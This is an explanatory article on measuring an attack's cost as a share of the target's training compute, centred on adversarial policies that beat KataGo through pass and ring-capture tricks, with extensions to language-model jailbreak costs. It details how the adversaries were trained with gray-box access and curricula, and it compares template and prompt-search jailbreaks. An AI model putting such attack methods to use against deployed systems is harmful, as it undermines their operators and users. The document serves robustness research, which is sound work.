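# Attacker-to-victim compute ratios: reporting an attack's cost as a share of its target's training compute

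## The compute ratio and why attacks are reported with it

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It beat KataGo in more than 97% of games.

That 14% is a compute ratio, a way of stating how much work it takes to make a trained AI system fail, relative to the work of building the system. In symbols,

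R(s) = C_A(s) / C_V

where C_V is the compute that went into training the system under attack (the victim) and C_A(s) is the compute an attacker needs to reach success level s. In Go, s is a share of games won. R is therefore a curve, and a figure such as 14% is one point on it. Against a lightly modified KataGo, the same attacking program was already winning 64.6% of games after 4.7% of KataGo's training compute, and 94% after 7.6%.

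Compute is measured here as an amount of arithmetic. The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of these operations, using numbers (the weights) that training adjusts. One evaluation of the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked takes about 33 billion FLOPs, compared with about 0.7 billion for their own, much smaller network. The Go studies measure whole training runs in processor time instead, using the V100 GPU-day, which is the work that one Nvidia V100 processor does in a day. Wang and colleagues estimate that training took 2,223 GPU-days for the attacking program and at least 15,881 for KataGo.

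### The victim and the adversary

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo's developer trained the program. KataGo starts from random moves and improves by playing itself, without using human games. It played about 4.2 million games in its first main run. Given a position, its network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program runs a tree search. It walks forward from the current position through possible continuations, favoring moves that have looked good so far, moves the network rates as probable, and moves it has hardly examined. Each walk adds a position to the tree. After a set number of walks, the program usually plays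 the move it has examined most. During training, the network learns to predict the outcome of this search, so the next search starts from better estimates.

The number of positions searched per move, counted in "visits", is a measure of compute spent during play. Wang and colleagues estimate that Latest, the KataGo network they attacked, plays like a weak professional without search. It becomes superhuman somewhere past 128 visits, and their main tests gave it 4,096.

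The attacking program is an adversarial policy, a rule for choosing moves that wins by provoking the victim's mistakes while making only legal moves. Wang and colleagues trained theirs with what they call victim-play, a version of KataGo's own training method in which the program plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own side's moves. The resulting adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of such a game and collapses shortly before the capture, often one move before.

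Wang and colleagues gave the attacker "gray-box" access, meaning it could feed any position to the victim's network and read the outputs but could not see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. White-box access would also include the weights, while black-box access would reveal only the victim's moves.

### Ruling out a stronger player

A high win rate by itself proves little, because a copy of KataGo that is trained for longer or allowed to search deeper will beat the older KataGo. Wang and colleagues call this a degenerate "attack" and give it as the reason for tracking the adversary's training time and its computing time during play.

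An ordinary strong player can win often enough to look like an attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) spent nine rounds training a KataGo network to resist adversaries. They also had it play the ordinary network they had started from, with equal search on both sides. The ordinary network won 66% of the games with 77% of the resistant network's training compute, though it had not been trained to exploit any opponent. The most likely explanation is that the resistance training reduced general playing strength somewhat.

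A ratio of 77% is weak evidence that the two players are similarly built, but a ratio of a few percent does not establish that the attacker found an exploit. ELF OpenGo, a superhuman Go program from Facebook, took about 74 GPU-years on V100s to train, and KataGo surpassed it after 1.4. If ELF counts as the victim and KataGo as the attacker, the compute ratio is about 1.9%, roughly a seventh of the well-known 14%, at a success rate slightly above one half. But KataGo did not attack ELF in any useful sense. It plays better Go because Wu found better ways to train. In one modest change, Wu had the network predict who would own each point of the board at the end of the game, as well as who would win. The winner alone doesn't show where the network went wrong, whereas errors in predicted ownership identify the region it misjudged.

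Wang and colleagues grant that a more efficient training method might produce a stronger agent than KataGo in a fraction of the time, and they would hesitate to call that an attack. So they add a second condition, non-transitivity. Among ordinary players, strength is roughly transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A usually beats C. Their adversary is instead part of a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary.

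There is a fair amount of evidence for the last link. One of the paper's authors, a novice at Go, played the adversary by hand and won by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Wang and colleagues concede that this test was flawed, because the adversary plans its moves using a model of its opponent, and against humans it still used KataGo's network. They conjecture that a correct model would have helped little, since the adversary transfers poorly even between versions of KataGo. That seems right, given how far a beginner's rank is below the strength of the program the adversary defeats.

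With KataGo and ELF the circle never closes. An amateur who loses to ELF will lose to KataGo too.

An adversary can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different network design, using fairly little compute, and then beat it in 78% of games with another ring-capturing adversary. That adversary used 467% as much compute as the victim, most of it inherited from an earlier adversary. The attack is clearly an exploit, but its compute ratio is high.

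### Training-compute robustness

What quantity is an attack like this measuring? Tseng and colleagues supply a definition. Let π be a policy for playing Go that uses a fixed amount I of compute per move. Its p-level training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of compute that suffices to train an adversary that

- defeats π in at least a share 1 − p of games, and
- itself uses no more than I per move.

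The minimum is over a set of possible training schemes, meaning different attack algorithms and settings. Dividing this minimum by the compute needed to train π gives what they call relative training-compute robustness. With s = 1 − p, this equals R(s) if C_A(s) is the least compute with which some scheme in the set would succeed.

No experiment can find that minimum, since nobody can try every attack. Each measured ratio is therefore an upper bound, so the 14% means "at most 14%". A low ratio is stronger evidence than a high one, because it shows that the victim is weak, while a high ratio may only mean that the attack was inefficient.

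The definition also makes 1 a natural mark on the scale in Go. A policy playing against itself wins half the time, so an attacker can always reach s = 50% by repeating the victim's training from scratch, which takes C_V of compute. The ratio at that level therefore cannot exceed 1. For other levels, a normal player can be trained by self-play until it wins the required share of games, and the compute used, divided by C_V, is an upper bound on the ratio. The ordinary network that won 66% of its games gives a bound of 77% at that level.

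An attacker that has the victim's weights can copy the victim and win half its games without training, so the compute needed for a 50% win rate is zero for every victim policy. KataGo's weights are public, so the compute ratio would mean very little without the gray-box rule, which the researchers imposed on themselves.

The cap on compute per move also affects which attacks count. At 4,096 visits, KataGo uses roughly 1.4 × 10^14 FLOPs per move. The adversary searches 600 visits, so even if each visit required one evaluation of its own network and one of KataGo's, it would use about 2 × 10^13 FLOPs, or about 15% as much. Without search, however, KataGo evaluates its network only about once per move, so the adversary uses more compute per move than its victim. The definition therefore excludes a result from Wang and colleagues in which a different adversary beat searchless KataGo in 99.9%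 of games at a compute ratio of 0.13%.

Tseng and colleagues think the idea extends naturally beyond Go. A general agent would be robust in this sense if only adversaries with large computational resources could make it fail dramatically. They leave the formal definition to others, and parts of the Go definition will not apply. Someone must define a dramatic failure, which the rules settle in Go. The argument from self-copies also fails, because a chatbot does not play matches against itself. Nothing then keeps the ratio below 1, and a ratio of 1 means only that the attack used as much compute as training the system did.

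The ratio also depends on what counts as one success. A Go adversary trains once and can then play any number of games, while an attack on a language model may have to start afresh for every harmful request. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) computes the FLOPs for attacking a whole dataset and divides by the number of examples, on the grounds that an attacker cares how much compute it takes to get one chance at breaking the model. Researchers have also begun to normalize defense compute by training compute. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) tracks how attack success changes with cumulative defense compute, expressed as a share of pretraining compute, which is the compute used in a language model's main training run.

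### Other ways to state the cost

In computer security, a system's work factor is the effort an adversary must spend to breach it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, discusses it as a comparison between the cost of getting around a protection and the resources of a likely attacker, and cautions that it fits computers imperfectly. The compute ratio also starts from roughly the effort an attack takes, but compares it with the compute the defender used for training instead of the attacker's resources. A tiny ratio can therefore describe an attack that hardly anyone could mount. For a model that took 10^26 FLOPs to train, a 1% attack takes 10^24 FLOPs, which is itself a substantial training run. The KataGo attack had a much higher ratio, 14%, but was within reach of a few academics and a non-profit laboratory.

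To judge whether a given attacker could carry out an attack, we need its absolute FLOPs. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues for using absolute FLOPs in language-model evaluation, with explicit reference to the work factor. FLOPs do not depend on the chip or the software, and they can be converted into energy, GPU-hours or dollars using a factor for the hardware or the rental contract. A criminal or an insurer would ask for the figure in dollars, but dollar figures date quickly because the price of a FLOP changes from year to year.

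Most language-model studies count queries instead, reporting how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. This suits a provider who wants to know how many suspicious requests will reach its servers before one gets through, but it is a poor measure of effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared two attacks on a model with 8 billion parameters, each limited to ten queries. One wraps a harmful request in stock templates, and the other tests 128 candidate edits to the prompt at every step. The template attack needed about 41 trillion FLOPs per prompt to break the model on half of the requests, while the other needed about 521 trillion.

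None of these units measures skill. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the adversary's game records, learned the ring trick, and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. His attack used no additional compute, but it relied on the 2,223 GPU-days spent finding the trick and on his years of learning Go, which only a count of expert hours would include. Those hours matter more than the 14% for predicting how far an attack will spread once it is public.

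The ratio helps show whether the training compute that makes a system capable also makes it hard to beat. Because it has no units, it can be used to compare attacks on systems of very different sizes and across hardware generations. However, it depends on how efficiently the victim's developer used compute. If KataGo's developer had arrived at exactly the same network by a method that used fifty times as much compute, roughly the gap between KataGo and ELF, the same attack would have a ratio of about 0.3%, even though the result of every game would be the same.

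## Counting the attacker's compute

Wang and colleagues trained two adversaries against KataGo by the same method. The pass adversary, which wins by getting KataGo to pass too early, took 20.4 V100 GPU-days to train. The cyclic adversary, which captures rings of stones, took 2,223.2 GPU-days, and the 14% figure is based on it. It took 109 times as much compute because it trained on eleven times as many games (about 1.01 million against 92,000) and each game used about ten times as much compute.

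### What happens in a training game

In victim-play, the adversary learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to play like KataGo. It starts from random weights because the gray-box rule forbids copying KataGo's weights, and because Wang and colleagues hoped a random start would lead it toward KataGo's weaknesses rather than slightly stronger ordinary play. A random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so wins and losses alone would teach it very little. It can still learn from lost games because it uses KataGo's extra training targets, such as who ends up owning each point of the board.

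The adversary also searches before each move, using 600 visits. KataGo's ordinary search predicts the opponent's replies with KataGo's own network, which makes sense in self-play. An adversary that did the same would be planning against a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search so that it consults KataGo's network whenever it is KataGo's turn. At a position x where the adversary is to move, the search steps to the move c with the largest value of

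V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average of the adversary's estimates of its own chances in the positions already examined after c, P(c) is the probability its network assigns to c, and N is the number of positions examined so far. The constant α sets how strongly the search favors moves it has rarely tried. At a position where KataGo is to move, the search feeds the position to KataGo's network and samples a move from the resulting probabilities. Only positions where the adversary is to move, or where the game is over, count toward V and N. When the search ends, the adversary picks its move at random, with higher odds for moves with higher N(c).

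This procedure models KataGo exactly if KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength if it searches. An exact model of a searching KataGo would have to run KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree, which multiplies the compute by the number of visits KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues tried that version in some test games but trained with the one that takes less compute. The less accurate model probably lost the adversary some games. A Go expert on the team studied ten games that the cyclic adversary lost. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo rescue the stones, sometimes because its search had assumed that KataGo would not defend.

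Against Latest, nearly all the compute in the adversary's search goes into running KataGo's network. The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers and about 1 million weights, while Latest has 40 blocks and 47 million. Tseng and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the 600 visits call the victim's network. At 33 billion FLOPs for each evaluation of KataGo's network and 0.7 billion for the adversary's, one move takes about 10^13 FLOPs, of which the adversary's network accounts for only 2%. If the adversary had also used a 40-block network, each evaluation of that network would have taken 48 times as much compute, but the whole search would have taken only twice as much.

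### Ever stronger victims

Wang and colleagues used a curriculum so that the adversary could sometimes win. It first played a weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one when its win rate passed a threshold. Weak versions were freely available because KataGo's developer publishes networks from the program's whole training history.

The pass adversary trained against a curriculum of six networks, all playing without search. The first came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and the last was Latest. The adversary moved to the next network each time it won more than half its games. The trick it learned depends on how Go is scored once both players pass, which ends the game. Human players then agree on which stones are as good as captured and remove them, but the computer rules that KataGo trained on score the board largely as it stands. The pass adversary secures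 one corner and leaves stray stones in the area that KataGo controls. KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99.5% and passes without capturing those stones, so it gets no points for the territory around them. The adversary then passes too and wins.

Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it cannot pass while it has a legal move outside the territory it securely owns. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games against the patched program. They then started over from random weights and trained the cyclic adversary against the patched program.

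This time the curriculum had 28 stages. It began with a very early KataGo network, the same size as the adversary's, and reached Latest at the eleventh stage, still without search. After that, the network stayed the same while the search grew from 2 visits to 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. The adversary now had to win 75% of its games to advance.

In the early stages, KataGo's side of the game uses almost no compute, with about one network evaluation per move compared with about 600 for the adversary's search. The two sides use about the same amount once Latest reaches 300 visits. At 4,096 visits, a KataGo move takes about 13 times as much compute as an adversary move, and at 131,072 visits more than 400 times as much, before allowing for evaluations that KataGo stores and reuses.

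According to Tseng and colleagues, the first 227 million of the run's 545 million training steps took 164 GPU-days, by which point the adversary could beat Latest playing without search. The remaining 318 million steps took about 2,059 GPU-days, nine times as much per step. About 93% of the attacker's compute therefore went into extending the attack from a KataGo that does not search to one that does.

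This is also why the cyclic adversary used 14% of KataGo's training compute but played less than 2% as many games. KataGo trained on about 56.6 million games, averaging 24 seconds of V100 time each, while the cyclic adversary's games averaged 190 seconds. The pass adversary's opponents never searched, so its games averaged 19 seconds, and its share is about the same in both units, at 0.16% of KataGo's games and 0.13% of its compute. Counting games instead of compute would have understated the cyclic attack's share by a factor of eight, and counting training steps would have put it at 4.6%.

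Most of the attacker's compute goes into running the victim, so the total depends on how much compute the victim needs to run as well as on how well hidden its weakness is. If each evaluation of KataGo's network took ten times as much compute, the same million games would take nearly ten times as much, even though the flaw was no harder to find. If the attacker trained against an online service instead of a private copy, the operator would supply the compute for running KataGo.

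### Converting four types of GPU

Wang and colleagues trained on four types of Nvidia processor, none of which was a V100. To convert between them, they measured how fast each type generated training games, the step that uses most of the compute. The conversion for the cyclic adversary is as follows.

| Processor | Days used | V100 GPU-days per day of use | V100 GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 61.8 | 1.07 | 66 |
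| A6000 | 348.6 | 1.70 | 594 |
| A100 (40 GB) | 299.7 | 2.84 | 852 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 222.9 | 3.19 | 711 |

About 933 days of actual processor time thus become 2,223 V100 GPU-days. The pass adversary needed only 12 days on A6000s, which become 20.4.

These factors measure speed on one task and would differ for another program. Wang and colleagues do not say which networks or search settings they used for the timing. That could matter, because a chip's advantage in quick games between small networks may not carry over to games in which a 40-block network searches 131,072 positions. The A100s account for 70% of the converted total, so a 10% error in their factors would change the 14% to 13% or 15%. The decimal place in 2,223.2 therefore means very little.

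### What the totals leave out

Both adversaries started from random weights, so neither total leaves out compute used to train an earlier network. Many later attacks on Go programs use a warm start, meaning that training begins from an existing network, so their compute can be reported in two ways. A cumulative ratio counts all the compute since random initialization, and a marginal ratio counts only what the attacker added after a stated point, such as the warm start. The two ratios are equal for the original cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues report cumulative totals.

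The adversaries did benefit a lot from KataGo in other ways, using its training code, hand-designed inputs and extra training targets. Wang and colleagues say the attack could in principle run on any similar training system, but it would presumably have needed much more compute on an older, less efficient one. The published early networks also helped. Tseng and colleagues later did without intermediate networks by starting each curriculum with the finished victim at very low visit counts, though their adversaries had warm starts.

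The totals also exclude several other training runs that Wang and colleagues mention without saying how much compute they used. They ran early experiments against a KataGo network slightly older than Latest, and for comparison they trained an adversary against a much earlier one. They trained another adversary starting from the weights of an early KataGo network, and it learned to exploit a flaw that the patch had created. The patched KataGo could not pass in some standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones, so it moved and lost them. This adversary did not work against the unpatched program.

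Runs like these should not count under Tseng and colleagues' definition of robustness, which is based on the least compute that suffices for an attack. But someone deciding whether to attack a new system doesn't know in advance which run will work, and has to allow for failed runs too. The cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against KataGo playing with search. An attacker with a smaller compute budget might have stopped before then and concluded that KataGo was robust. If the runs with no reported compute used as much as the successful one, the attacker's total came to 28% of KataGo's training compute. Wang and colleagues give no figures that would allow a better estimate.

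The pass adversary's success led to the patch and so to the ring attack, but adding its 20.4 GPU-days only raises the ratio from 14.0% to 14.1%. The patch probably mattered more than the compute. On their project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers explain that they applied it to force the adversary to learn a more interesting attack. Tseng and colleagues kept the patch on whenever their adversaries trained against a victim with fewer than 100 visits, so that they would not relearn the pass trick. The 14% is therefore the compute used to find a flaw after the patch had closed off an easier one. However, the pass trick could not have achieved the same result with less compute, because it stops working once KataGo uses 32 visits or more.

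Some of the counted compute was wasted. Only 35% of the training games used the full-size board, and 11% used boards smaller than 12 by 12, on which the cyclic adversary never sets up its ring. A better mix of board sizes might have lowered the ratio.

Wang and colleagues do not say whether the totals include the processors that tested the adversary during training. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, the project's code has an optional testing program that uses its own GPU, separate from the GPU that updates the network and the ones that play the games.

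The paper also gives no figure for working hours, and much of its eleven authors' work does not show up as GPU time. One of them devised a board position that black can always win with a simple strategy, but that KataGo loses as black in 40% of games against itself. That position inspired the project. Others designed the new search, wrote the patch and studied the games to work out what the adversary was doing. For a team starting from nothing, this work could easily have been a bigger obstacle than the compute.

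### Discovery, adaptation and repetition

An attacker has to find an attack only once. If D is the compute for discovering it, A the compute for adapting it to each new victim, and r the compute for using it in one game, then attacking k further victims and playing n games in all costs

D + k·A + n·r

assuming for simplicity that every adaptation costs the same. The 14% is D divided by KataGo's training compute. It says nothing about A or r, which determine how much damage the attack can do once it exists.

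Repeating the attack takes very little compute. The games on the project page against KataGo at 4,096 visits lasted between 347 and 500 moves. At 10^13 FLOPs per move, the adversary uses at most about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOPs in such a game, less than KataGo uses for twenty moves. Other attackers also don't need to spend compute finding the attack, since the team has released its trained adversaries and their training data.

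A human who has learned the attack can repeat it without using any compute. The Go expert on Wang's team won 14 of 15 games on the public server KGS against a KataGo bot that the team had not set up. He also beat KataGo and another superhuman program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 positions per move. He got the program to surround a small group of his stones, then surrounded the resulting ring and made its capture certain before the program responded to the threat. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Other players have since used ring attacks against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is closed-source, which shows that an attacker can find a flaw in an open program and use it against one whose network they cannot query.

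The trained adversary carries over to other programs much less well. Wang and colleagues tested it without further training against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF. With so few wins, the true rates could be half or double those figures. Tseng and colleagues got a similar result, 2.5%, against their own program with a different network design. Even the best humans almost never beat Leela Zero or ELF by ordinary play, and this adversary loses to amateurs, so a few wins are enough to show that the programs share the flaw, though the attack is not reliable. The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's moves, whereas a human who understands the ring can adjust to a different opponent during the game.

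The compute needed for adaptation lies between the other two and varies a good deal. After KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, the original adversary almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute used for discovery, and it reached a 47% win rate against the new version at 4,096 visits. Two crashes wasted some of that compute. Tseng and colleagues fitted this adapted adversary to a still newer KataGo in only 293 GPU-days. Adapting an attack can also weaken it against its old target. After the 1,155 GPU-days, the adversary's win rate against Latest had dropped from 97% to 56%.

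Starting from a model that took more compute to train does not always help. Tseng and colleagues started one adversary as a copy of Latest itself, which had been trained with far more compute than any adversary. After 50 million training steps its win rate had not changed, whereas their other adversaries had made clear progress by then.

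## Counting the victim's compute

Wang and colleagues ran the attack on KataGo themselves, so they could count the GPU-days it took. They had to estimate KataGo's training compute, because more than half of the training data behind Latest came from volunteers' machines.

Two training runs produced Latest. KataGo's developer ran the first between December 2019 and June 2020 (the "2020 run" below). Volunteers then continued training from that run's best networks in a public distributed run, which produced Latest in June 2022.

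The training history on KataGo's GitHub page gives the number of V100s in the 2020 run: 28 for the first 14 days, 36 for the next 24, and 46 for the remaining 119. The total is

14 × 28 + 24 × 36 + 119 × 46 = 6,730 GPU-days

To add the distributed run, Wang and colleagues scaled this figure by the amount of training data. KataGo's data come in rows, each holding one position from a self-play game and the answers the network should learn to give there. The best network of the 2020 run had 1,229,425,124 rows behind it, and Latest had 2,898,845,681. The estimate is therefore

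6,730 × 2,898,845,681 / 1,229,425,124

The paper prints the result as 15,881, but the multiplication gives about 15,869. Correcting the error raises the ratio from 13.999% to 14.010%, which still rounds to 14%, but the paper's "less than 14%" is no longer strictly true by its own method.

### The cost of a row

Scaling by rows assumes that a row from the distributed run took at least as much compute, on average, as a row from the 2020 run. If that holds, 15,869 is a lower bound on the victim's compute, and 14% is an upper bound on the ratio for this attack.

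Wang and colleagues give two reasons to believe it. First, the distributed run used only networks of 40 blocks or more, whereas the 2020 run started with 6-block networks and moved to larger ones. Second, the distributed run used more search. In self-play, KataGo gives some moves a full search and the rest a shorter one, and only the fully searched moves become training rows. For most of the 2020 run, a full search took 1,000 visits and a shorter one 200. In the distributed run, these rose to 1,500 and 250.

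The assumption might fail mainly because of KataGo's cache. The program stores its network's evaluations and reuses them when a search returns to the same position, whether on a later turn or through a different order of moves. According to the developer, this typically saves 20% to 50% of the compute implied by the visit count. If the distributed run reused far more evaluations than the 2020 run, its rows could have taken less compute despite the larger networks. Wang and colleagues say this might invalidate their bound, but they assume that larger networks and deeper searches outweigh the effect.

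### From 14% to 10%

Tseng and colleagues later estimated the same network's training compute at 21,681 GPU-days. This lowered the attack's ratio from 14% to 10%, although the attack had not changed.

The new estimate differs in how it prices the distributed rows. Wang and colleagues had used the average for the whole 2020 run, including the first 38.5 days, when small networks generated 38% of the rows with only 19% of the compute. Tseng and colleagues used the last 118.5 days, when networks of 30 and 40 blocks generated 760,807,175 rows on 46 GPUs. That works out at 5,451 GPU-days, or 7.2 per million rows, compared with 5.5 for the run as a whole. They then multiplied by 1.25 to allow for the deeper searches. For a network trained on D rows, their estimate is

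C_V = 6,730 + 1.25 × (D − 1,229,425,124) × 5,451 / 760,807,175

This version of the formula applies up to 3.211 billion rows. The developer increased the search again in March 2023, and the factor is 1.75 for rows after that point.

Each of the two changes accounts for about half of the increase. The factor of 1.25 is crude, as Tseng and colleagues admit, and probably too low. It matches the growth in the cheap searches alone, while the full searches grew by 50%. In KataGo's 2019 run, Wu used the full search for a quarter of moves. If that share stayed the same, the average number of visits per move rose from 400 to 562.5, or by 41%. The table shows the ratio under each assumption for the cyclic adversary, which took 2,223 GPU-days.

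| What the estimate includes | KataGo's GPU-days | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The 2020 run only | 6,730 | 33% |
| Distributed rows at the 2020 run's average | 15,869 | 14.0% |
| Distributed rows at the late 2020 rate | 18,691 | 11.9% |
| The same, with 25% more search (Tseng and colleagues) | 21,681 | 10.3% |
| The same, with 41% more search | 23,550 | 9.4% |

These figures also let us check whether caching invalidates the lower bound. In the worst case within the developer's range, the cache saved 20% of the compute in the 2020 run and 50% in the distributed run. A distributed row would then take 62.5% of the compute Tseng and colleagues assume, or about 5.6 GPU-days per million rows. That is still slightly more than the 2020 run's average of 5.5, so the lower bound still holds, but only if their other assumptions do.

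The 10% figure is the better estimate, and it is consistent with the 14% figure, which is a cautious upper bound. Tseng and colleagues use the new formula to calculate ratios for later KataGo networks, so those ratios should be compared with the 10% figure.

### Efficient and wasteful victims

Even an exact count would depend on how efficiently the developer trained the victim. KataGo's 2019 run took 513 GPU-days to surpass ELF OpenGo, which had taken roughly 27,000 GPU-days to train.

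The two final networks were the same size, so an adversary would use about the same amount of compute per game against either. If finding a flaw took 1,000 GPU-days in each case, the compute ratio would be 3.7% for ELF and 195% for KataGo. ELF would look fragile and KataGo robust, even though both attacks used the same amount of compute.

Wu traced part of the gap by removing features of KataGo's training one at a time and measuring how much longer the program took to reach the same strength. Training took 1.65 times as long without the extra predictions about score and ownership, and 1.6 times as long without layers that summarize the whole board. The factors for all six features he tested multiply to about 9. Wu added these features to speed up learning, and nothing suggests that they make KataGo harder to exploit. Together, they would still raise the ratio of a fixed-compute attack about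 ninefold, because they reduce the victim's training compute.

KataGo's training runs show how quickly such a count goes out of date. Its first serious run, in February 2019, lasted 7 days on up to 35 V100s. The second surpassed it in three and a half days on no more than 28. The 2020 run needed 12 to 14 days on 28 GPUs to surpass the second run's final network, which had taken 19 days. Today, training a program as strong as Latest might take much less than 21,681 GPU-days. That figure would be fairer for comparing victims from different years, but measuring it would mean training the program again.

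Some of the compute in the total also added little to the victim's strength. From day 117 of the 2020 run, the developer experimented with outside data. In KataGo's records, the 40-block network rose only from 1,687 rating points on day 117 to 1,690 on day 145.5, over roughly 1,300 GPU-days. It then gained 229 points in under two weeks, mainly because the developer reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. The four flat weeks may have produced useful data, but a developer who had reduced the rate earlier might have reached a similar network with less compute, and any attack on it would have had a higher ratio.

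### What belongs in the total

A ratio can count only the victim's final training run or include everything that led up to it. For KataGo, the choice makes little difference based on the available records. Including the two 2019 runs adds at most about 760 GPU-days to the final run's 21,681 and lowers the ratio from 10.3% to 9.9%. The records give no total for the smaller experiments between runs. Both estimates exclude up to three GPUs that at times trained extra networks for users with weak hardware.

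A similar question is whether to count compute wasted by mistakes. Tseng and colleagues trained their program with a different network design and at a higher numerical precision than it needed, which slowed training. The training took 1,247 GPU-days, but they report 563, their estimate for a properly configured run. They corrected the adversary's additional training in the same way, from 711 GPU-days to 409. The 467% ratio for this attack uses the corrected figures. With the compute both sides actually used, it would be about 235%. The corrected ratio is more useful for judging how hard the program is to beat, while the uncorrected one records what happened. Readers can choose between them because the paper gives both.

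The difference between cumulative and marginal compute applies to victims as well as attackers. If the count for Latest began with the distributed run, the victim's total would be about 14,950 GPU-days and the ratio 15%. The gap between the two counts is far larger for networks that started from a finished KataGo and received a little extra training against attacks. A study should use the same rule for both sides. Dividing an attacker's marginal compute by a victim's cumulative compute makes the attack appear to need less compute than it did, because the marginal count leaves out earlier training, which may be most of the total.

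Producing a victim's training data can also take compute. In the 2020 run, 40 of the 46 GPUs generated games and no more than 4 trained the main networks. A newly introduced network learned from games that earlier ones had played, and both estimates for Latest include the compute for those games. Many language models also learn partly from text written by another model (the teacher), but the usual count covers only the new model's own training run and leaves out the teacher's compute.

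Regulators have had to settle some of these questions because several duties under the European Union's AI Act depend on training compute. The European Commission (2025) attached an annex on training compute to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. The guidelines treat training compute as cumulative, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). If a smaller model is made from a larger one by distillation (training the small model to imitate the large one) or quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits), the total includes the original model's compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

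This rule can change a compute ratio by a factor of about 100. If a model used 10^23 FLOPs of its own training to imitate a teacher trained with 10^25, an attack of 10^21 FLOPs comes to 1% of the smaller model's own compute, but about 0.01% of the total including the teacher's. The larger total makes sense for a regulator who wants to stop developers from avoiding the obligations on a powerful model by distilling it into a smaller one. It makes less sense for measuring robustness, unless the small model learned from its teacher how to resist attacks.

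### Estimating a language model's training compute

Researchers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with the approximation

C_V ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is now the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOPs. Training then works backward through the network to find out how each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, or 4N, and the sum is 6N per token.

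PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, which matches the figure in the guidelines.

The approximation ignores some of the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another, and this arithmetic grows with the length of the text. For models that activate only part of their network for each token, N has to be the number of active parameters. The formula counts only the tokens included in D, so if D refers to pretraining, the result leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores.

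For some attacks, the ratio can be calculated without knowing the victim's parameter count, N. An attacker who runs a copy of the victim on T tokens, without any backward passes, uses about 2NT FLOPs. Dividing by the victim's training compute, 6ND, gives T/(3D). For the model with 3.3 trillion training tokens, an attack using 1% of the training compute would process about 99 billion tokens.

For closed models, though, D is usually unknown too. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally publish neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens for their leading models. Under the Commission's guidelines, the rule of thumb is that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*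 notes that substitute thresholds apply where the company cannot be expected to know or estimate that figure. An outside researcher who attacks a closed model has the same problem but no substitute threshold.

Outsiders can try to estimate training compute from the hardware instead, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieved (its utilization). The research institute Epoch AI uses this method for its database of AI models. When a developer doesn't report the type of chip, Epoch may have to guess it from the company and the year.

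Utilization introduces considerable error even when the chip and the hours are known. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, which implies that the chips ran at roughly half their rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic. In its estimates of what companies spend on training, Epoch AI assumes utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At the pretraining rates, the same hours would yield between 2.0 and 4.6 × 10^23 FLOPs.

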